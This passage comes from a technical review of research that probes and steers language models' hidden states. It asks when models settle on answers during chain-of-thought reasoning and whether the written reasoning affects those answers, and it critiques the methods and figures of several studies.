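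Smaller models took longer on the same questions. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the probe began near chance on MMLU-Redux and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. This suggests that the timing depends on how hard a question is for the particular model.

### Written changes of mind

Boppana and colleagues also tested whether phrases such as "wait" accompany a change in the predicted answer. They had Gemini label the steps in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses, the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. The labelled steps made up 2.0% of the reasoning in those responses and 4.5% in the rest.

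Reconsiderations are more common when the answer is uncertain, but their timing doesn't reliably indicate when the answer shifts. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, they were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as in other stretches. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, reconsiderations tended to come before the shift. The results also varied with the window size and the threshold for a shift.

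The probe's prediction stayed the same in one of DeepSeek-R1's responses and changed in another. On a history question, the probe predicted the eventual answer with over 90% confidence from the start, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

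### What an answer probe may be detecting

A probe can also appear to find a settled answer when it has only detected what the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* tested this with Qwen3.5-4B on synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 97% of the time. At the same position, a probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected from guessing. The final-answer probe was still at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, but it was right 86% of the time one token before.

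The pattern reversed for Qwen3-8B on MMLU, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. That supports the interpretation in *Reasoning Theater*, which used similar questions and a similar kind of probe. But this experiment differed from the earlier one in model, task and probe, so it isn't clear what caused the reversal.

### Answers readable before any reasoning

If a probe can predict the answer before the model writes anything, the answer can't have come from the written reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five ordinary chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. To build the probe, they took the average hidden state at the last token of the prompt before "yes" answers and subtracted the average before "no" answers. AUROC here measures how well the probe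 separates questions the model will answer "yes" from those it will answer "no".

| Task | AUROC, range over five models |
|---|---|
| Does a sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 |
| Is an action socially acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 |
| Is a statement about sports plausible? | 0.808–0.961 |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688–0.878 |

Scores were lowest on logic, where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most. On the anachronism task, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered only 67% of the questions correctly, yet the probe predicted the model's answers with an AUROC of 0.988. A probe that detected only the true answer could not have done this, so the hidden state must also have contained information about the mistakes the model was about to make.

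A model can still change an answer it settled on early. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning on anachronisms with dots, the models changed only 2–14% of their correct answers, so they mostly did not need the reasoning to reach them. When the researchers instead used reasoning in which a small mistake implied the opposite answer, the models changed 52–78%.

Cox and colleagues then steered the models by adding the "yes" direction to the hidden states, or subtracting it, at every token after the prompt. This often reversed correct answers, more often than steering in random directions of the same size did. Very strong steering in a random direction also changed up to about half of the answers, as expected if the model were just guessing between two options.

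Steering sometimes changed the argument to fit the new answer. In one case, a model claimed that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player, which made a statement about him plausible. In another, however, it correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were. Cox and colleagues use the coherent but false arguments as evidence that steering did not simply damage the model's reasoning. This evidence is only partly convincing, because in a random sample of 200 of these responses, a language model judged that 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow, compared with 47 that argued consistently from a false premise.

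They also steered while the model was writing its final answer, so the intervention may have pushed it towards "yes" or "no" without changing any answer settled earlier. Steering had a negligible effect on GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model they tested. Its final answer was also much harder to decode in advance, except on anachronisms. Perhaps reasoning models settle more of their answers during the reasoning.

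### The sentence where the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which reasoning models settle. They cut each chain after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence in it:

rise at sentence i = confidence after sentence i − confidence after sentence i − 1

They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary. The abruptness of the rise is the interesting result, since every chain has a largest rise by definition. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Confidence usually stayed near its starting level until the boundary and near its final level afterwards.

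Across four benchmarks of mathematics, logic and science, Gemma 4 26B often settled on its final answer after 13–23% of its reasoning, while GPT-OSS-20B took 43–68%. Before settling, the models sometimes favoured other answers with high confidence. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS-20B's chains of thought were more than twice as long when they included such temporary answers.

To check whether the later text mattered, the researchers changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to AIME 2025 problems by up to 5 and forced an answer:

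| Where the numbers changed | Answers kept, 20% of numbers changed | Answers kept, 50% changed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the boundary, later text removed | 61% | 27% |
| After the boundary, earlier text intact | 95% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly mattered more. But Scalena and colleagues go too far in describing the later text as having little or no effect, because heavy changes to it altered more than a quarter of the answers. The comparison also makes changes to the later text look less disruptive, because the model could still rely on the intact earlier reasoning.

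Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family affects the boundary's position more than difficulty does, while Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. The two groups may disagree partly because Scalena and colleagues excluded chains for questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning. Those questions are the most likely to have an early answer.

### Planted mistakes

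Another test is to put a mistake in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult puzzles, mostly about reasoning.

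| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Planted mistakes did more damage to Gemma and Llama on tasks that were harder for those models. The mistakes did much less damage to the reasoning model, and the damage did not follow the same order across tasks.

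The mistakes on GSM8K were changed numbers or operations, while those on the other tasks were false statements. Jia and Mu therefore also tested Gemma with false statements on GSM8K and with changed numbers on a difficult arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. The false statements led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, and the changed numbers did so 64.5% of the time, so the difference between easy and hard tasks doesn't come only from the type of mistake.

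The size of the difference is less certain. On a random sample, human annotators put the rate for BIG-Bench Hard at 24%, compared with 44% under the original labels. The two figures differ mainly because the automatic scoring had marked some correct answers as wrong. The annotators put the rate at 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order is unchanged.

A model can ignore a planted mistake without having already settled on its answer, because it keeps writing after the mistake and can return to the question and redo the calculation. This may be common on GSM8K, where the sums are short and easy to repeat. A model forced to answer immediately has no chance to do this, so the two tests measure different things.

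### Arithmetic that happens during the reasoning

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) found no early answer on problems made of short equations. In a typical problem, A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and the model has to find A. It writes out B = 5, substitutes it into the other equation, and gets 6. The researchers generated the problems at random and trained linear probes to read the value of each variable at every token and layer.

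The table shows the best probe accuracy at any position before the reasoning began and at any position during it, for nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters.

| Value | Before the reasoning | During the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| B (one addition) | 29–67% | 95–100% |
| A (needs B first) | 18–26% | 93–100% |

The probes could sometimes predict B in advance, so the models seem to have done part of the easier calculation while reading the question. For A, the probes had the same accuracy, 17.8%, on five of the nine models, probably because they had learned only which digit was most common. Probe accuracy rose a few tokens before the model wrote each value.

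Kudo and colleagues also replaced hidden states with ones saved from a different problem. Replacing those from the reasoning could change the final answer, but replacing those from the question after the model had written its reasoning could not. This is good evidence that the models were calculating as they wrote. But the prompts included worked examples in the same format, so the models may not work this way when the prompt doesn't show them how to solve the problem. A linear probe could also miss an answer that the hidden state encodes nonlinearly.

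### Recall or a quick calculation

An early answer can come from memory or from a calculation the model doesn't write out, and timing alone doesn't show which. Suppose a question asks for the cost of 4 tickets at $12 each, and the model answers $48 before writing any reasoning. It may have memorized the answer, or it may have multiplied 4 by 12. The truncation curve would look the same in both cases, and a probe could read the answer equally early.

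A researcher can distinguish a stored answer from a calculated one by changing the question and again forcing an answer without written reasoning. If the question now asks about 7 tickets, a stored answer would still be $48, while a calculated one would be $84.

| Forced answer to the edited question | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| $48 | The model recalled the original answer or overlooked the change |
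| $84 | The model can calculate the answer silently |
| Anything else | Unclear, since the new numbers may be harder |

A correct answer to the edited question doesn't prove that the model calculated its answer to the original, since it might have recalled that answer even if it could have calculated it.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* tested models by truncating their reasoning and by editing the questions. Without any written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved roughly a fifth of the school mathematics questions in languages such as English and French. As it received more of its reasoning, most of the early gains in accuracy came before the correct answer had appeared in the text. On AIME problems, early correct answers were rare. These results are consistent with both recall and calculation that the model did not write out. Only the results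 on edited questions suggested that recall was not the main explanation, because models gave the original question's answer in a minority of cases.

A model must rely on memory to answer a history question correctly, even if the question has been edited. It may have learned the fact from many ordinary documents without ever seeing the test question. An early answer shows that the fact was easy to retrieve, but is not evidence of contamination.

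Models also settle on an answer early when they presumably can't have stored it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied a model that predicts future events. When forced to answer before any reasoning, the model gave its usual final answer on 67% of test questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points and corrected just 4% of the wrong early answers.

A late answer doesn't rule out recall either. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that written reasoning can help models retrieve stored facts, even for questions that don't need to be broken into steps. A model might write down related facts until one of them helps it recall the answer. Truncation would then show the answer appearing late, even though the model recalled it rather than derived it.

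### Starting again with the same budget

A solution can also seem to reach a breakthrough when the model is close enough to the end to finish within the token limit. Suppose a solution takes 3,000 tokens, and a researcher cuts it at different points and allows about 1,000 more tokens each time. The model fails when it continues from token 500 but succeeds from token 2,000. A steady calculation would produce the same result, so this doesn't show that the model had an insight in between. To tell the difference, the researcher can have the model start again from the beginning with 3,000 tokens.

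Bulut ran this comparison on 89 MATH problems with two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, which gives 178 combinations of problem and model. He cut each solution at points from 16 to 8,192 tokens and sampled four continuations from each. Every continuation could use 1,024 tokens of reasoning plus 512 for the answer. He also sampled fresh attempts with budgets from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens and calculated

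advantage at token t = success rate when continuing from t − success rate when starting afresh with t + 1,024 tokens

Bulut counted progress as more than a restart could match if the continuations succeeded at least 75% of the time, their advantage was at least 50 percentage points, and fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens had not already reached 75%.

| Result | Gemma-4 | Ministral-3 |
|---|---|---|
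| Continuations succeeded from a 16-token opening | 26 | 17 |
| Fresh attempts succeeded with 4,096 tokens | 4 | 33 |
| Progress that a restart could not match | 1 | 0 |
| Continuations succeeded, but without a large enough advantage | 3 | 2 |
| Continuations succeeded only from the last cut | 0 | 8 |
| Not solved reliably | 55 | 29 |

Only 1 of the 178 cases met the standard. This may understate how common breakthroughs are, because a later breakthrough could have appeared in only 51 cases. In the other 127, the model either succeeded from the opening or never succeeded reliably. In 37 of the 51, the model could succeed from a fresh start with 4,096 tokens, so most of the apparent breakthroughs marked the point where the rest of the solution became short enough to fit the token budget.

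The partial solutions were still useful. Bulut looked more closely at 13 of Ministral-3's problems on which continuations had succeeded only from the last cut. On the nine where he could match the budgets exactly, continuing always beat restarting, typically by 31 percentage points. But with the largest budget, fresh attempts reached the 75% mark on 11 of the 13. The earlier reasoning mainly saved tokens and rarely led to solutions that fresh attempts couldn't find.

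Larger budgets helped Ministral-3 much more than Gemma-4. Among problems in the largest group that were not solved from the opening, Ministral-3 solved none from scratch with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192, while Gemma-4 stayed at 10–12%. The individual success rates are rough because there were only four attempts at each point. Large reasoning models might also show more real breakthroughs.

### Reading "let me compute" and "wait"

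When a model writes "let me compute", a calculation will probably follow, but a reader can't tell from the phrase whether the answer depends on it. In the equation problems of Kudo and colleagues, the models did seem to calculate as they wrote. On an easier question, a model might write the same phrase with the answer already settled. A researcher can check by forcing an answer just before the phrase and again after the calculation. If the answer changes to match the result, the calculation probably mattered. If the first answer already matched the result, the model may have remembered it or calculated it silently.

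Several uses of "wait" in one response are modest evidence that the model was uncertain, at least for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, and a single use is much weaker evidence. Scalena and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B often wrote hedging and rechecking sentences after its answer had settled, and that these sentences rarely changed the forced answer. The rechecking may have another function, such as confirming a result, which a test of the final answer alone would not detect.

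The word "wait" also doesn't show that the model has found something a new attempt would not. Even when the answer changes right after it, as in the Python example, another attempt at the same question might reach the revised answer directly.

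## Testing whether the signal changes the answer

To test whether a model uses the information that a probe detects, researchers change the model's hidden states along the probe's direction and check whether its answers improve. Changing them along directions for correctness has not reliably improved accuracy. In one experiment, changing them along a direction for problem difficulty did raise accuracy, perhaps because it stopped the model from getting stuck.

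### What an intervention can show

One of the wrong solutions in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* concerns 52 cows that each give 5 litres of milk a day. The model correctly calculates 260 litres a day, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7 to get the weekly total. The probe gave this solution an error score of 0.93. If the probe's direction records only how hard the problem is, moving the hidden state along it won't replace the 30 with a 7. If moving the hidden state did repair such mistakes, the direction would probably play some part in the reasoning.

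A model might also use a difficulty signal to decide how much to write or which method to try. Steering along a direction that encodes only difficulty could then change accuracy, so a change in accuracy doesn't prove that the direction tracks the model's attempt rather than the problem's difficulty.

A failed intervention doesn't prove that the direction tracks difficulty, either. The direction may track the attempt accurately without any later layer using it. The model may hold the same information elsewhere, or the researcher may have picked the wrong layer, token or strength. Even a signal the model uses may indicate only that something is wrong. Steering usually adds the same vector for every problem, so it can't supply the specific number that one problem needs, such as a 7.

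Probe weights can also be the wrong vector to add. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* points out that a linear probe uses some of its weights to cancel noise. Suppose one number in the hidden state is a useful signal plus noise, and another is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first. Adding its weights to the hidden state would therefore lower the second number, even though that number has nothing to do with correctness.

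### Four attempts to fix the errors

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their probe to improve the answers of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The first was steering. They took the direction ŵ that raises the probe's error score, scaled it to length 1, and subtracted part of each hidden state h along it:

new h = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ

At α = 1, this removes the component along the error direction. Larger values reverse that component, and at α = 8 it is seven times its original size.

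| α | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 53% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 61% |
| 2 | 55% | 62% |
| 5 | 56% | 60% |
| 8 | 47% | 64% |

The largest gains were 3 and 4 percentage points, which could be chance. The formula also moves the hidden state towards the error side, rather than away from it, when h · ŵ is negative. Subtracting a fixed amount of ŵ would have been a cleaner test.

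For the second method, the researchers sampled several solutions and chose the one with the lowest error score. With eight samples from the 3B model, the chosen solution was right 63% of the time, compared with 60% for a random choice and 67% for a majority vote. The results with twelve samples were no more encouraging, although at least one of the twelve was right for 88% of problems with the 3B model and 91% with the 7B model. This method doesn't change the hidden states, so it tests how well the probe ranks solutions, not whether the model uses the signal.

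The third method was to ask the model to review its solution and correct any errors. Reviewing every solution lowered accuracy from 60% to 57% for the 3B model and from 70% to 67% for the 7B model. Using the probe to choose between the original and revised answers brought accuracy back to its starting level. When the researchers requested a review only for wrong answers, accuracy rose by one percentage point. For the 3B model, the review fixed about one wrong answer in forty. Even a perfect error detector would have helped little here, because the model could rarely correct its mistakes.

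The fourth method, patching, copies hidden states from one run of the model into another. Yuan and colleagues used problems that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others. They copied states from a correct attempt into a new one, either replacing the new attempt's states or blending the two. They also tried subtracting the error direction on the same problems.

| Change to the hidden states | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B |
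|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replaced with states from a correct attempt | 35% | 33% |
| Blended, 30% from the correct attempt | 52% | 20% |
| Blended, 50% from the correct attempt | 0% | 7% |
| Error direction subtracted, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Error direction subtracted, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude from the four experiments that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", and they call patching the strongest test.

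### When patching wrecks the output

Incoherent output is weak evidence about what the error signal does. A hidden state contains much more than that signal, including information about the text so far and the next token, so states from another solution may not fit the text the model is now continuing. This mismatch could make the output incoherent even if the model does use the error signal.

The half-and-half blend did more damage than full replacement, although it contained less of the correct attempt. This suggests that mixing the states was itself harmful. For example, if a model's usual states lay on a circle, the midpoint between two opposite states would be the centre, which never occurs in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that several common interventions move hidden states outside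 their natural range. Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers, while others activate pathways that are normally inactive. Those pathways can also produce the behaviour a researcher hoped for, so successful interventions need checking too.

A simple control would be to patch states from one wrong attempt into another, or from one correct attempt into another. If the output still collapsed, correctness would not explain the collapse. Yuan and colleagues report no such comparison.

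In one of their results, however, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. Every 7B figure in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, so the test may have used only 15 problems. The gain would then be two problems, too few to show whether the intervention works.

Patching doesn't always corrupt the output. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* copied single states from a chain of thought into a prompt asking for an immediate answer. On average over 25 tasks, 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen2.5-7B led to the right answer. For each question, the researchers then averaged the states that worked and subtracted half the average of those that didn't. Turning the prompt's last hidden state to point in this direction raised accuracy from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for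 Qwen. A direction averaged over all the questions in a task gave 46% and 50%, no better than the plain prompt.

The researchers needed the right answers to sort the states, so each direction may contain the answer or part of the solution. On a yes-or-no question, some states would also lead to the right answer by chance. Still, the contrast fits the cow example, because the changes that helped were specific to each question.

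### A puzzle with a label at every step

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger search for a direction that improves reasoning. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters on a version of the numbers game from the television show *Countdown*. The player combines six numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number at most once. The model writes out each move, and it writes a marker when it abandons a sequence of moves and returns to an earlier position. It solved 71% of the test puzzles.

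A program can check whether the target is still reachable after each move. Suppose the numbers are 3, 10 and 50, and the target is 503. Multiplying 10 by 50 leaves 3 and 500, which add up to 503. Adding 3 and 50 first leaves 10 and 53, which can't make 503, so the model has to go back. The label therefore changes within an attempt whenever the model enters or leaves a dead end.

Nwadike and colleagues call these labels exact, but the example in their paper is wrong. They say that 425 cannot be made from 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450, yet 450 − 50 ÷ (3 − 10 ÷ 10) = 425. The mistake may be only in the text. If the labelling program made the same kind of mistake, some of the labels would be wrong too.

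They trained probes to predict both reachability and the correctness of the final answer. The AUROC for the final answer was above chance early on and rose to about 0.94 by the end of the attempt. They then built steering vectors in three ways:

- the weights of a probe
- the average hidden state in correct cases minus the average in incorrect ones
- a vector adjusted directly, with the model frozen, to make a correct final expression more likely

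None of the three improved the answers consistently. In the main tests on attention heads, no setting corrected more than 5 of the 256 answers. The average-difference vector corrected 5 and spoiled 4, the directly adjusted vector corrected 5 and spoiled 3, and probe weights applied to all the heads corrected 3 and spoiled 7. Steering at more points changed more answers, but mostly for the worse. The effects on whether the next position was still solvable were also small and mixed.

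At the model's usual accuracy, about 74 of the 256 answers would have been wrong without steering, so steering had plenty of room to improve accuracy. A test of this size could miss a gain of one or two percentage points, but a gain of ten would have been obvious. The search for good settings was less thorough than it might seem from the number of tests, because the reported comparison of steering strengths used only 16 validation puzzles per strength.

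The directly adjusted vector is the most informative of the three because it didn't have to match any signal a probe had found. Its failure suggests that adding one fixed vector may be a poor way to improve this kind of search, whatever the vector represents. However, the vector was at a disadvantage because the researchers adjusted it using text the model had already written, then tested it while the model wrote new attempts.

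### What the puzzle controls for

Nwadike and colleagues trained the model from scratch on generated puzzles, so they knew exactly what it had seen, which removes most of the concern about contamination. They also kept all puzzles with the same target in the same part of the data. This matters because different puzzles can have nearly identical solutions. For example, 2 + 8 × 25 = 202 solves any puzzle with a target of 202 that includes 2, 8 and 25.

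The step labels also help distinguish reasoning from problem difficulty. The puzzle stays the same throughout an attempt, so a score based only on the question can't track a label that changes partway through.

But puzzles still differ in difficulty. In one example from the paper, the numbers are 1, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 100, and the given solution takes one step for a target of 101 and five for 103. The reported AUROC is pooled across puzzles, so it may partly reflect these differences. Reachability has the same problem, since a puzzle with many solutions has fewer dead ends. A position with two numbers left also offers far fewer ways to reach the target than one with five, so a probe could use how many numbers remain as a clue.

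A stricter test would compare two positions from the same puzzle with equally many numbers left, where the target can still be reached from only one position. If the probe could distinguish them, neither the puzzle's overall difficulty nor the stage of the search would explain the result.

### A direction that makes the model stop

Another way to keep difficulty out of a direction is to contrast two positions within one attempt, as Jayabahu and Adeleke did to build their halting direction. In each of 457 correct attempts by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they found the point where the probability of the right answer's first token reached 0.9 and stayed there. They then subtracted the average hidden state before that point from the average after it.

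To see why this helps, treat the hidden state as a sum of parts:

hidden state ≈ problem + position in the text + progress towards an answer

The problem part is the same before and after, so it cancels in the subtraction:

after − before ≈ change in position + change in progress

The change in position doesn't cancel, because every "after" state comes later in the text. The resulting direction may therefore represent being later in the text as much as having found an answer. One could reduce the problem by comparing two attempts at the same question, at a token position where the model has settled on an answer in only one of them.

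Steering along the direction changed how long the model reasoned. At layer 6, the correlation between steering strength and length was −0.60, compared with +0.09 for a control direction of the same size. At layer 18, where the halting direction worked best, the correlation was −0.82. Mild steering there shortened the reasoning by 31% but lowered accuracy from 72% to about 56%. This is good evidence that the direction affects stopping, but steering along it doesn't improve the reasoning. As Jayabahu and Adeleke note, we would expect pushing the model towards its late states to make it finish.

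Stopping did much less harm once the model would answer correctly if forced to answer. The researchers used 24 problems to train the model to imitate the steered states from that point. On five other sets of problems, it then wrote 20–24% less reasoning, and accuracy changed by between −2.0 and +2.7 percentage points. On AMC problems, it wrote 24% less, compared with 2% less when they trained with the control direction. A random direction made the reasoning 3% longer.

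The control direction came from *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026), which looked for a signal of whether Qwen3-8B is "on the right track", using a game in which the model guesses a hidden rule. Steering Qwen3-8B towards high value made it more likely to predict that its answer would be correct and less likely to backtrack. Steering towards low value did the reverse. These results show that a direction can influence a model's confidence and persistence, but not that it improves the answers. Jayabahu and Adeleke rebuilt the direction for the DeepSeek model and found that it was nearly perpendicular to their halting direction, so confidence in a guessing game and readiness to stop appear to be separate signals in that model.

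### Confidence before any reasoning

Jayabahu and Adeleke also warn that an answer's format can make its first token highly probable before the model has done any reasoning. For example, 3/7 and 5/9 may begin with the same token when written in mathematical notation. A model could therefore give that token a high probability by predicting only that the answer is a fraction.

On a set of easier problems, when this measure first showed high confidence, the model had not yet written either the right answer or its own eventual answer in 93–100% of cases. That could also happen if the model had calculated the answer silently, so the researchers recommend forcing a complete answer and grading it. On AMC problems, forced answers were right 16% of the time with no reasoning and 86% at the point where the model's confidence levelled off.

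The halting direction depends partly on the weaker measure, first-token probability, which set the boundary between "before" and "after". In 27% of the correct attempts, this probability rose above 0.9 and fell back before it settled. The steering results don't depend on that boundary being exact, but they can't show that the direction represents knowing the answer.

The same caution applies to the first-token probabilities that Lan and colleagues used to look for recall. Their comparison with twin questions should cancel much of the effect if the two answers have the same format.

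### When steering towards "easy" helps

Lugoloobi and Russell got a more positive result when they steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 along a difficulty direction, which they took from the weights of a probe trained on human difficulty ratings. Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, and the gains were clearest at the greatest strength they tried. Steering towards "hard" generally lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, although weak steering helped on the hard ones.

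The steered model's answers were also shorter and contained more Python code, so this result may only seem to contradict the idea that a direction for difficulty shouldn't repair reasoning. In the paper's main example, the unsteered model repeated one meaningless word until it reached the 3,000-token limit. With steering, it wrote a solution using code and gave the correct answer, 64.

Preventing such loops can raise accuracy without improving any solution the model would have finished anyway. Suppose a model solves 65% of problems, finishes 25% with a wrong answer, and gets stuck in a loop on the other 10%. If steering prevents every loop and the model then solves half of those problems, accuracy rises to 70%, even if the 25% it originally got wrong stay wrong.

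This could explain why steering helped here but failed elsewhere. Nwadike and colleagues' puzzle model wrote a readable final expression 99.3% of the time, so there were almost no unfinished answers for steering to fix. In the cow problem, the model also finished its solution, but it got a number wrong. Steering towards "easy" may also favour a method that suits this model, such as writing code. Lugoloobi and Russell tried steering on only one model and acknowledge that the effect may be specific to it.

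To test this explanation, a researcher could stop the loops another way, such as by penalising repeated words, and then steer the model again. If most of the gain disappeared, steering had mainly been helping the model finish. If the gain remained, the researcher could ask for solutions without code and compare the difficulty direction with random directions of the same size. Any improvement that remained after these checks would be much better evidence that the direction affects the reasoning itself.
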